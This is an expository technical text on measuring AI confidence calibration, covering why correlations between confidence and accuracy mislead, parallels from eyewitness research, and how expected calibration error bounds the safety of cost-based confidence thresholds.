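Fable 5's weak-looking correlation is most of what calibrated scores with the same spread would produce. The model was still badly calibrated. When shown the three answers with no other context, it was right 94 percent of the time with a mean confidence of 67 percent. DeepSeek's near-zero correlation is harder to interpret because its scores varied so little, as Lee points out. GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation is also indistinguishable from zero. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o are more worrying because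 their correlations are significantly negative, meaning these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. All of these results come from three short texts, and the answers within a session were not independent, so the correlations are less certain than their sample sizes suggest.

### How eyewitness research met the problem

Eyewitness researchers had this argument decades earlier. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch a staged crime, try to pick the culprit out of a line-up and rate their confidence. Early studies found correlations between confidence and accuracy of about 0 to 0.20. A 1995 meta-analysis by Sporer and colleagues found an average of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, show that researchers kept citing even this figure as evidence of a weak relationship,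 and that courts followed them. In 2005 the Georgia Supreme Court referred to a "scientifically-documented lack of correlation" when it told trial courts to stop inviting jurors to consider a witness's certainty.

Juslin, Olsson and Winman (1996) showed that the correlation can be low even when witnesses are perfectly calibrated, because it depends on how their answers are distributed over the confidence scale. They recommended plotting accuracy at each level of confidence instead. A 2006 experiment by Brewer and Wells found correlations of only 0.32 and 0.36 for its two culprits, although accuracy rose from 26.6 percent among witnesses who were 0 to 20 percent confident to 84.9 percent among those who were 90 to 100 percent confident.

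Wixted and Wells made up data for 30 witnesses to explain the discrepancy:

| Confidence rating | Witnesses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

Over the 30 single answers, r is 0.36, so confidence accounts for 13 percent of the variance in correctness. Over the five averages, r is about 0.98, so confidence accounts for 96 percent of the variance. A juror wants to know how likely a single witness is to be right at a stated level of confidence, which can be read from the last column but not from either correlation.

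Wixted and Wells also changed what counts as an error. A line-up contains one suspect and several fillers, whom the police know to be innocent. Because fillers are not prosecuted, Wixted and Wells argue that courts should look only at witnesses who picked the suspect. They reanalysed three of the experiments in the 1995 meta-analysis, with an average r of 0.37, and found that suspect identifications were 97 percent accurate at the highest level of confidence and about 61 percent at the lowest.

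Accuracy depends heavily on which errors they count. In one of their examples, 80 witnesses confidently pick the culprit from eight-person line-ups, and another 80 confidently pick someone from line-ups without the culprit. Accuracy over all the picks is 50 percent. If the line-ups are fair, only about one in eight of the wrong picks lands on the innocent suspect, so accuracy over picks of the suspect is 89 percent. Both figures assume that half of all line-ups contain the culprit. If only a fifth did, and witnesses behaved the same way, the 89 percent would fall to 67 percent.

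Wixted and Wells limit their claim about high confidence to first identifications under what they call pristine conditions. In these conditions, the line-up has only one suspect, who does not stand out, the witness is told that the culprit may be absent, the officer running the line-up does not know who the suspect is, and the witness states their confidence immediately. *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, a later experiment with children and adults, takes their phrase "remarkably accurate" to mean at least 95 percent correct, a threshold other researchers can test.

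In *Convicting with confidence?* (2020), Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues accept that low initial confidence is a warning sign but object to relying on high confidence. Other researchers had claimed that witnesses in cases later overturned by DNA evidence were almost always unsure at first. Berkowitz and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether this is true. Witnesses in 34 of 161 such trials testified that they had been unsure at first, but full recordings of the identification procedure existed in only four cases. They add that a witness may have seen the suspect's photograph in a newspaper before the line-up, and no line-up procedure can undo that. They also cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were right only about 60 percent of the time when they were 100 percent confident.

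The evidence on poor viewing conditions is mixed. *The effect of pre-event instructions on eyewitness identification* lists six studies in which the relationship between confidence and accuracy broke down when witnesses had a poor view, although one of them also contains evidence that it held. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund thought Wixted and Wells too cautious. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*, they used the same analyses to argue that confidence can be informative even when conditions are not pristine. By then the dispute had moved from the size of the correlation to how accurate highly confident witnesses are, and under which conditions.

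### A high correlation can hide useless thresholds

AI researchers can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, with a confidence of 0.95 in every right answer and 0.90 in every wrong one. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, because all the right answers share one confidence value and all the wrong answers share a lower one. But the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 for the right answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones, so ECE is 0.475. A threshold of 0.9 accepts all 100 answers, including the 50 errors. A threshold of 0.95 would accept only the right answers, but an operator who knew only the correlation could not find it.

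The correlation does not reveal the problem because adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a positive number, leaves r unchanged. The slope of a fitted line is more informative. If the scores are calibrated, the best-fitting straight line for predicting correctness from confidence has a slope of 1 and passes through the origin. In this example the slope is 20.

Papers that report both the trend and its distance from the diagonal avoid the mistake. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) tests language models on questions about software development. Accuracy rose with stated confidence in every model, so the paper suggests that users should prefer the more confident answers. But all the models fell well below the diagonal, so a user could not take a stated 90 percent literally. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tests how well models forecast benchmark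 scores. It finds that the average error tends to fall as the required confidence rises, but notes that this does not establish calibration.

A correlation can be high even when confidence fails on the errors that matter most. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. On topics outside the training data, the average correlation was 0.04 for the untrained models' stated confidence and 0.73 for a trained probe. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 0.81 on medical questions. But it greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25 percent, the rate for random guessing. Its predictions correlated better with how strongly it favoured one option (r = 0.94) than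 with whether that option was right.

These correlations are not comparable with those in the eyewitness studies or in Lee's table, because Yax and colleagues measured accuracy on each question as the probability the model gave to the right option, not as a 1 or 0 for a single answer. This removes the randomness of a single outcome, so predictions that matched this accuracy exactly would have an r of 1, however narrow their range.

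### Averages over bins, models and benchmarks

Averaging answers within bins raises the correlation between confidence and accuracy. If a calibrated system's confidence scores are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the correlation r is 0.19 for single answers. If an analyst sorts a very large number of these answers into ten bins by confidence, the accuracy in each bin almost equals its mean confidence, and r over the ten bins is almost 1. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't measure how far a single answer can depart from its bin's average.

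The bins could also lie on a straight line even though confidence doesn't match accuracy. If mean confidence in four bins is 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and accuracy is 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, then r is 1, although the system is right only half as often as its scores indicate. Wixted and Wells warn that the correlation could be perfect while highly confident witnesses are only 60 percent accurate. This can happen when r is calculated from averages, but when it is calculated from single answers, an r of 1 requires every answer at the highest score to be right.

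*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) fits lines to the average accuracy at each level of confidence. All the slopes differ from zero (p < 0.001), and the paper calls the relationships robust but notes that the models are systematically overconfident. The p-values are evidence that accuracy changes with confidence, but they don't show whether answers given with 90 percent confidence are correct 90 percent of the time. With enough answers, even a tiny slope would be statistically significant.

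A high correlation between confidence and accuracy across models doesn't show that any one model is more confident when it is right. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and each gives all its answers a confidence equal to its own accuracy. Across the models, r is 1, but within each model, as with Model A, confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The finding that more accurate models are more confident is therefore no reason to trust a particular confident answer.

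The pattern also does not always hold. In Lee's tests without added context, the correlation between the six models' mean confidence and their accuracy was about −0.5, though six models are too few for a reliable estimate. The most accurate model is not always the best calibrated. On the 200 multiple-choice questions in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy, 82.7 percent, but its calibration error on a smoothed version of ECE was 0.115, higher than Claude Opus 4.6's 0.059.

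Some papers compute the correlation between a model's accuracy and confidence across benchmarks. A high value doesn't show that the model is well calibrated or that it is confident when correct, but *The Magic Correlations* (2026), which computes the correlation within each category of ability, interprets a high positive value as a sign of both. A model with accuracies of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on three benchmarks and mean confidences of 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 would have an r of 1, despite being overconfident by 0.60 on the first. Because each benchmark is a single point, the correlation also can't show whether the model was more confident on the questions it got right.

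*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) correlates accuracy with ECE instead. It finds a strong negative correlation for all the reasoning models it tests, including an r of −1 for Gemini, and concludes that they are poorly calibrated. But a model would also get an r of −1 if its confidence was always 0.95 and its accuracy on three tests was 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, because its ECE would be 0.05, 0.25 and 0.45. The correlation does suggest that confidence failed to fall on harder tests. However, ECEs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 could give the same r, so the evidence for poor calibration has to come from the size of the ECEs. The paper also expects a well-calibrated model to have a correlation near zero, but a model that was overconfident by about 0.3 on every test would have one too.

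For verbal confidence, a high correlation across datasets can be a bad sign. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) studies phrases such as "fairly certain". It measures a phrase's confidence as the accuracy of the answers that contain it, and correlates this with the model's overall accuracy on each dataset. If answers marked "fairly certain" are 90 percent accurate on an easy dataset and 50 percent accurate on a hard one, the correlation is high. An operator who accepted every such answer would then have five times the error rate on the hard dataset.

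### How the mix of cases changes the correlation

The value of r for single answers also depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose a model gives every easy question a confidence of 0.95 and every hard question 0.35, and both scores match its accuracy. On a test with equal numbers of each, r is 0.63. For the same model on a test with only hard questions, r is undefined because every confidence score is the same.

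*The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this by comparing answers to questions of similar difficulty. The researchers gave the open model Gemma 3 12B simple visual comparisons and controlled how hard each one was. Among equally difficult comparisons, higher confidence still predicted correct answers. A one-unit increase in the confidence measure multiplied the odds of being right by about 4 when the model judged size and by about 7 when it judged shape. This is stronger evidence that confidence reflects more than the difficulty of the question.

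Accuracy affects rank correlations too. If no confidence scores are tied and every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, Spearman's coefficient is 0.87 for a model that is right half the time but only 0.52 for one that is right 90 percent of the time. AUROC is 1 in both cases, so it is better for comparing tests of different difficulty. Accuracy also limits the correlation when confidence is yes-or-no. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right and labels 50 of its answers "sure", all of them right, r is only 0.23.

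In some tests, the correlation between confidence and correctness (r) mostly reflects which answer the model gives. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) tested eight image-reading models on a yes-or-no question about brain MRI slices from two collections. In IXI, which contains scans of healthy people, every "yes" is wrong. In BraTS, which contains scans of brain tumours, "yes" answers were right more often than "no" answers for every model. For all eight models, r had opposite signs on the two collections.

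This can happen if a model's confidence depends only on which answer it gives, which is a simpler explanation than the model being less confident when wrong on one collection but not on the other. Suppose a model gives every "yes" a confidence of 0.9 and every "no" 0.8. On healthy scans, every "yes" is wrong and every "no" is right, so r is −1. On a test where 72 of its 80 "yes" answers and 12 of its 20 "no" answers are right, r is +0.33. *Answer or Defer?* found something close to this in the four models with detailed results. Right and wrong "yes" answers had nearly the same average confidence, as did right and wrong "no" answers. Calculating r separately for "yes" and "no" answers would reveal the problem.

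Selecting cases by confidence also lowers the correlation. A calibrated system with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 has an r of 0.58. If an operator sets a threshold of 0.8 and calculates r only for the accepted cases, which the system handles alone, r falls to 0.19, and at a threshold of 0.95 it falls to 0.09. Accuracy among the accepted cases rises from 50 percent with no threshold to 90 percent and then 97.5 percent. An operator who checks only these cases could mistake the fall in r for a failure of the confidence scores, even though the threshold is working as intended.

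### What a correlation is good for

A correlation doesn't require confidence to be a probability, so researchers can use it where they can't calculate ECE, for example with ratings from 1 to 5. It also works when accuracy is a matter of degree. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) describes three models that gave each student assignment a mark and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers correlated confidence with the size of the error in the mark, so a useful confidence score would have had a negative r. The r was −0.001 for Claude, 0.049 for Gemini and 0.113 for GPT.

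The narrow range of the confidence scores could by itself explain those values, since the scores' standard deviations were only 3 to 5.4 points and each model repeated a single value in 39 to 56 percent of its responses. Whatever the reason, the scores could not help the researchers give more weight to the more reliable marks, because they barely varied and didn't fall as errors grew. The researchers instead weighted each model by how accurate its marks had been on a separate set of assignments.

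A clearly positive r justifies investigating confidence further, but it isn't enough to set a threshold. *CAMEL* (2026) uses confidence to decide when a model that judges which of two responses is better should think again before answering. In six models, high-confidence judgements were right more often than low-confidence ones, and *CAMEL* treats this as support for a single threshold across all cases. The pattern supports reconsidering the less confident judgements, but whether one threshold suits every case depends on the error rate above it on each benchmark. *CAMEL* also notes that the spread of scores differs between models. The same threshold could therefore accept most of one model's judgements and few of another's.

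Correlation is also useful for comparing two ways of extracting confidence from the same answers, because the questions and accuracy are then the same for both. The result is easier to interpret if the paper also reports the mean and standard deviation of the confidence scores, from which a reader can calculate the r that perfect calibration would produce.

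## Why a low calibration error does not make a confidence threshold safe

An operator can calculate a confidence threshold from the harm of a mistake and the burden of a referral, treating each confidence score as the answer's true chance of being right. A low ECE does not justify this, because ECE is an average over all answers, and those above the threshold may be a small share of them.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

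Suppose a right action costs nothing, a wrong action costs $L$, and referring a case to a person costs $R$. If an answer's confidence score $c$ is its true chance of being right, acting on it costs $(1-c)L$ on average. Acting is at least as good as referring when $(1-c)L \le R$, or

$$c \ge 1 - \frac{R}{L}.$$

The billing company's threshold of 0.9 is right if a wrong answer costs ten times as much as a review. If a review costs $R = 1$ and a wrong answer costs $L = 1{,}000$, the right threshold is 0.999.

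Machine-learning researchers call this Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version in which the penalty for a referral can differ from case to case. *Answer or Abstain* (Jiang, 2026) points out that when there are only two possible answers, the rule leads to referrals only if the penalty for a referral is less than half the penalty for an error. This is because the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

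Some benchmarks build the same calculation into their scoring. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold in the prompt, but lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where the formula gives 3. It also concedes that penalties based on real harms would be ideal but impractical, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users.

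Doctors use a similar rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in 1975 as the therapeutic threshold. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile when $pB \ge (1-p)H$, where $p$ is the probability of disease, so the threshold is $H/(B+H)$. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, cite a benefit of 89 and a harm of 1 for colorectal cancer, which gives a threshold of about 1.1 percent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where they want to be nearly certain of cancer before giving chemotherapy.

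Calibrated probabilities are attractive here because people for whom errors have different consequences can all use the same probabilities and apply different thresholds, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains.

The referral cost can be harder to estimate than it looks, because reviewers take time and make mistakes. If reviewers get a share $h$ of cases wrong, a referral costs $R + hL$, and the threshold falls to $1 - R/L - h$. With $R = 1$, $L = 1{,}000$ and reviewers who are wrong 2 percent of the time, the threshold is 0.979 instead of 0.999. Delay can also do harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice from AI systems, found potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. A referral to a doctor is much better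 than doing nothing, but it may not be if the patient has to wait a long time.

### When the scores near the threshold are slightly wrong

In an earlier example, answers with a score of 0.999 were only 99 percent accurate. With $R = 1$ and $L = 1{,}000$, the operator expects an average loss of 1 from acting on each of these answers, the same as from a referral, but the actual average loss is 10. ECE would be only 0.009 even if all answers had this gap between score and accuracy.

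The same gap matters much less at a lower threshold. If $L$ is 10 and $R$ is 1, the threshold is 0.9. Acting on answers scored 0.9 with an accuracy of 0.891 leads to an average loss of 1.09 per answer, 9 percent more than if their accuracy were 0.9.

Underconfidence makes a cost-based threshold too strict. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) tested software that sends each IT support ticket to one of eight queues. Gupta assumed that a wrong queue costs 5 and a human review costs 1, so Chow's rule gives a threshold of 0.80. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies had a lower average cost per ticket at a threshold of 0.60 (0.472) than at 0.80 (0.556). The coverage and accuracy at each threshold indicate that the classifier sent about 85 percent of tickets with scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to the right queue, so automating them cost less on average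 than reviewing them.

For this reason, *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to a system that queries medical databases, calibrates the confidence scores first. The paper notes that the rule is optimal only when the scores match the true probability of being correct. It is hard to tell when they match closely enough, and ECE is a poor guide.

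### How large the gap can be above the threshold

ECE does limit how far confidence and accuracy can differ among the accepted cases, but the limit depends on coverage. Let $A$ be the cases at or above the threshold, $\kappa$ the coverage, and $q(c)$ the accuracy at score $c$. The notation $\mathbf{1}_A$ means 1 for a case in $A$ and 0 for any other. Then

$$\bigl|E[c - Y \mid A]\bigr| = \frac{\bigl|E[(c - q(c))\,\mathbf{1}_A]\bigr|}{\kappa} \le \frac{E\bigl[|c - q(c)|\,\mathbf{1}_A\bigr]}{\kappa} \le \frac{\text{true ECE}}{\kappa}.$$

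The left side is the difference between mean confidence and accuracy among the accepted cases. The first inequality holds because taking absolute values stops gaps of opposite sign from cancelling. The second holds because ECE also includes the gaps of the referred cases, which can't lower it. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly tighter version that replaces ECE with a measure that is never larger.

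Every accepted case has a score of at least $t$, so selective risk is at most $1 - t + \text{ECE}/\kappa$. The next table gives the largest possible gap between mean confidence and accuracy among the accepted cases.

| True ECE | Coverage 50% | Coverage 10% | Coverage 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | no useful limit |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | no useful limit |

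A system could therefore meet a limit of 0.05 on expected calibration error and still get every accepted answer wrong, provided it accepted fewer than 5 percent of its answers.

The proof uses true ECE, but it also works for binned ECE on the test data if the threshold lies on a bin boundary. If the threshold falls inside a bin, overconfidence among that bin's accepted answers can cancel underconfidence among its referred ones, and binned ECE can be too low for the bound to hold.

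### A system with a tiny ECE and a 20 percent error rate

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases. It is perfectly calibrated on 9,900 of them, which all have scores below 0.99. The other 100 each have a score of 0.999, but only 80 are correct. The gap between confidence and accuracy for those 100 cases is 0.199, and they are 1 percent of the total, so ECE is 0.00199.

A threshold of 0.99 accepts only those 100 cases, and 20 of them are wrong, compared with the 0.1 errors expected from the scores. Dividing ECE by coverage gives 0.00199 / 0.01 = 0.199, which equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in the accepted cases, so no tighter bound holds in general.

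Measuring ECE would probably not reveal the fault. In a test of this size with ten bins, noise alone can produce a binned ECE of about 0.010, five times the true ECE here. A larger test wouldn't necessarily help. If the operator added another 90,000 well-calibrated cases with low scores, ECE would fall to about 0.0002, but the accepted cases would be no more accurate.

Using a confidence threshold can lead to a greater loss than referring every case. If each referral has a loss of $R = 1$ and each error a loss of $L = 1{,}000$, the threshold is 0.999, which accepts the same 100 cases. Referring all 10,000 cases would give a total loss of 10,000. Using the threshold gives a loss of 9,900 from referrals and 20,000 from 20 errors, for a total of 29,900, about three times as much.

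Rossellini and colleagues prove that ECE limits the decision loss, which is the payoff lost by acting on stated confidences instead of the accuracies they correspond to. In these units, the loss per case is at most $L$ × ECE. In this example the limit is 1.99 per case, or 19,900 in total, which equals the extra loss. The loss is often far below the limit, as the next section explains, but an operator who knows only the ECE has to allow for a loss that large.

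Real systems can also have a low ECE and a poor threshold. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) tested models that use health records and chest X-rays to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient has. One model, MedFuse, had an ECE of about 2 percent, which they call deceptively low. Its AUROC was 0.739 on all patients but averaged only 0.705 when the most uncertain predictions went to a doctor. Retraining the model to give more weight to rare conditions raised its ECE to about 5 percent but improved its average AUROC with referrals to 0.764. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, so the original model's error rate among accepted predictions could still have fallen.

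A threshold may also accept every answer. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave all 2,000 answers in one test a confidence of at least 0.9. It got 91.1 percent right and had an ECE of 0.087. Because a threshold of 0.9 accepted every answer, the ECE was close to the actual gap between confidence and accuracy among accepted answers, but the threshold filtered out none of the errors. On another dataset, the model was just as confident but only 55.6 percent accurate.

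An operator who accepts only the most confident answers needs to know how accurate those answers are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* compares language models' confidence on a five-level scale with their accuracy. For almost all the models, the gap between confidence and accuracy was largest at the two highest levels, where an operator would put a threshold. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with a gap of only 0.008 at the highest level, although its gap reached 0.5 at another.

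*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) proposes computing calibration error over the accepted cases alone. In the 10,000-case example, this gives 0.199 instead of 0.002. The result still measures calibration, not the error rate. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) warns that choosing which cases to accept in order to improve calibration can lower accuracy on the accepted cases.

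Even metrics that count confident errors directly can look reassuring when coverage is low. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) reports a "False Trust" rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and have a confidence of at least 0.8. With a threshold of 0.99, the same calculation gives 0.2 percent for the 10,000-case example. Dividing that rate by coverage gives the selective risk of 20 percent.

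### What perfect calibration leaves open

If scores are perfectly calibrated, selective risk is at most $1 - t$, which may still be too high. A system that acts on a million cases a day at a confidence of 0.999 makes about 1,000 mistakes a day. Chow's rule allows this if the savings on referrals are large enough, because it minimises the average cost. An operator who must also keep the error rate below a fixed limit may need a higher threshold or a better system.

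Recalibration can also leave an operator with nothing to automate. Gupta tested four language models on the IT tickets, each with and without examples in the prompt. All eight combinations were badly overconfident, and recalibration cut their ECE to between 0.014 and 0.049. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but got only 45.9 percent right, and recalibration changed every score to 0.480. In seven of the eight combinations, no recalibrated score reached the 0.80 threshold, so staff would have had to sort all 1,000 tickets.

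Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples was the exception. It got all 19 tickets above the threshold right, but with so few tickets, the 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 82.4 percent. The prompts didn't define the eight categories, so better instructions might have helped the models.

Calibration also doesn't measure how much harm each error does. Suppose a company's system answers 1,000 billing questions, each with a confidence of 0.99, and 990 answers are right. 900 of the questions are about office hours, where a wrong answer costs 1, and 100 are about the amount owed, where a wrong answer costs 91. If errors are equally likely on every question, the average wrong answer costs 10. If referring a question costs 0.1, the threshold is 0.99, so the system acts on every answer. The company therefore expects the ten errors to cost about 100 in total.

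If all ten errors are about amounts owed, they cost 910. The scores are still perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 answers, but the errors fall on the questions where they cost the most. *The threshold model revisited* distinguishes the classic therapeutic threshold, in which probabilities and payoffs are independent, from cases like this one, in which they are not. The company could solve the problem with separate thresholds of 0.90 for office hours and about 0.999 for amounts owed. The system would then answer the 900 easy questions and refer the other 100, at a total cost of 10.

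Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, take this further and give each of 15,000 questions its own error cost. Language models compared questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a mistake would do the most and the least harm, and the researchers converted these choices into costs. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses $L$, and refusing an answerable question loses $C_R$. A model should answer when $p - (1-p)L \ge -C_R$, or

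$$p \ge \frac{L - C_R}{1 + L}.$$

With a penalty of 2 for refusing to answer, the confidence threshold is 0.50 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 5, and 0.97 when it is 100.

Lei and colleagues also included questions that a model should refuse, such as those with missing information. Qwen3.5 Plus, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiMo V2.5 all got about 61 percent of the answerable questions right, but their overall payoff scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.757, 0.820 and 0.748. The scores differ partly because of how often each model refused the questions it should have refused, not only because of how severe its errors were. The penalties for errors also depend on language models' judgements, although the researchers checked some of these against human ratings.

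Researchers can also lose information about severity when they define what counts as wrong. Siddiq and colleagues count code as secure only if it works and resists the test attacks. Their False Trust rate therefore combines broken programs, which a developer would probably notice, with working programs that an attacker could exploit.

### Choosing a threshold when ECE is all you know

Rothblum and Yona ask which threshold an operator should use knowing only that the scores have an ECE of at most $\alpha$. They compare thresholds by regret, which is the payoff from the best single threshold in hindsight minus the payoff from the threshold in use. For each threshold, they find the largest possible regret across all populations and all sets of scores within this ECE limit, then choose the threshold for which it is smallest.

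Let $t^*$ be the threshold that the costs would give with perfect calibration. Rothblum and Yona write their result for scores on a grid of $m$ steps. Dividing by $m$, and ignoring the width of a single step, gives the recommended threshold $\hat t$ on the usual scale from 0 to 1:

$$\hat t = \begin{cases} \max\left\{0,\; 1 + \alpha - \dfrac{\alpha}{t^*}\right\} & \text{if } t^* < \alpha \\[2ex] t^* & \text{if } \alpha \le t^* \le 1 - \alpha \\[1ex] \min\left\{1,\; \dfrac{\alpha\, t^*}{1 - t^*}\right\} & \text{if } t^* > 1 - \alpha. \end{cases}$$

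The last line matters most when errors cause large losses. To derive it, we measure payoffs in units of $L$, so that acting on a case with true accuracy $q$ gains $q - t^*$ compared with referring it. Suppose the operator uses a high threshold $t$. All the scores might be just below $t$ even though every answer is right. This requires an ECE of only $1 - t$, and the operator misses a gain of $1 - t^*$ per case. Alternatively, a share $\alpha/t$ of the cases might have scores just above $t$ even though those answers are all wrong. This requires an ECE of $\alpha$, and the operator loses $\alpha t^*/t$ per case.

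Raising the threshold $t$ reduces the largest possible loss from wrong actions but doesn't change the largest possible loss from missed gains. The two are equal at $t = \alpha t^*/(1 - t^*)$, so raising $t$ further leaves the worst case unchanged, even if the operator never acts.

For $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula leaves cost-based thresholds between 0.05 and 0.95 unchanged. Above 0.95, the recommended threshold rises steeply. A cost-based threshold of 0.951 becomes 0.970, and one of 1/1.05, or about 0.952, becomes 1. Under Rothblum and Yona's rule, the system acts only on scores above the threshold, so at a threshold of 1 it never acts. Below 0.05, where acting wrongly does much less harm than failing to act, the formula lowers the threshold, and below about 0.048 the system always acts.

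Under the formula, the operator with a cost-based threshold of 0.999 can act only if $\alpha$ is below 1/999, or about 0.001. Few tests could show that $\alpha$ is this small, because noise adds so much to binned ECE. Rossellini and colleagues also cite results showing that reliably estimating an upper limit on true ECE from data is fundamentally hard.

A threshold may still be unsafe when the formula leaves it unchanged. If the billing company has $L = 10$, $R = 1$ and an ECE of up to $\alpha = 0.05$, the formula keeps its threshold at 0.9. The worst-case regret is still $\alpha L$, or 0.5 per case, which is half the cost of reviewing every case. The threshold stays at 0.9 because the scores could be too high or too low, and moving it to guard against one error would increase the possible loss from the other.

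### The test on brain-injury patients

Rothblum and Yona tried their thresholds on records of 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23 percent of whom had died within six months. They fitted a model to predict the risk of death and measured the value of decisions by net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced this measure in 2006. In its standard form, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \text{TP} - \frac{t^*}{1 - t^*}\,\text{FP},$$

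where TP is the share of all patients who receive treatment and need it, and FP is the share who receive it and don't. The weight on FP comes from the therapeutic threshold. At a threshold of 0.2 it is 0.25, so four unnecessary treatments cancel one necessary one.

Suppose 230 of 1,000 patients need treatment, and a model selects 400 patients, of whom 170 need treatment and 230 do not. At a threshold of 0.2, the model's net benefit is 0.170 − 0.25 × 0.230, or about 0.11. Treating everyone gives about 0.04 and treating no one gives 0, so the model is worth using. If its net benefit were lower than that of the better of these two policies, researchers would call it clinically harmful.

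The brain-injury model was well calibrated on patients it had not seen and was useful at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.4. Rothblum and Yona then split the patients by whether they had suffered hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission, which was information the model did not have. The model's calibration was much worse for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds using it for them had a lower net benefit than ignoring it.

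Using the formula with $\alpha = 0.2$ effectively removed this harm. At that value, the formula changes only cost-based thresholds below 0.2 or above 0.8. It treats everyone when the cost-based threshold is below about 0.17 and no one when that threshold is above about 0.83, so over most of the range where it helped, it must have done so without using the model's predictions. To choose that $\alpha$, a hospital would have needed to expect an error of about 0.2, even though the model looked well calibrated overall.

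When Rothblum and Yona trained the model on a small share of the patients, the cautious thresholds improved average net benefit. As they increased the training data towards 80 percent of the patients, the larger values of $\alpha$ made the thresholds too cautious and lost much of the model's benefit, because its real calibration error was smaller than the formula allowed for.

Over 100 random splits of the patients, a version of the formula based on each model's actual maximum calibration error on the test data often reduced net benefit, while the ECE version gave a small average gain. Few patients had high predicted risks, so the maximum error was large in that range. As a result, the formula also changed decisions at low thresholds, where the model had been useful.

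*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) studies which policy performs best in the worst case when forecasts satisfy only some calibration conditions. If those conditions match the decision at hand, that policy can be to act on the forecasts as if they were fully calibrated, without extra caution.

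## Calibration measures designed for decisions

An operator who acts on confidence scores needs a calibration measure that can be estimated well from a test of reasonable size. A small value of the measure should also limit how much the operator can lose by trusting the scores. Rossellini and colleagues call a measure with the first property testable and one with the second actionable. True ECE is actionable but not testable. Researchers have proposed several replacements, most of which give up part of one property to get more of the other.

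### Why no test can reliably measure true ECE

Binned ECE has a known bias that a better estimator can't always remove. Suppose a system's scores are all very close to 0.8 but never repeat exactly, such as 0.80013 and 0.79982. In one population, every answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, so the system is almost perfectly calibrated. In another, each exact score has a fixed outcome: answers are always right at four fifths of the scores and always wrong at the rest, with no discernible pattern. The true ECE of the second population is about 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32.

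Because no score comes up twice, test data from the two populations look the same. In both, about 80 percent of the answers are right, in an apparently random order, and no formula can identify which population the data came from.

Chatterjee and Barber, in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give a precise version of this result for squared ECE, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. If a system's scores can take any value in some interval around $c$, then for every estimator there are populations for which its average result is wrong by at least (or arbitrarily close to)

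$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

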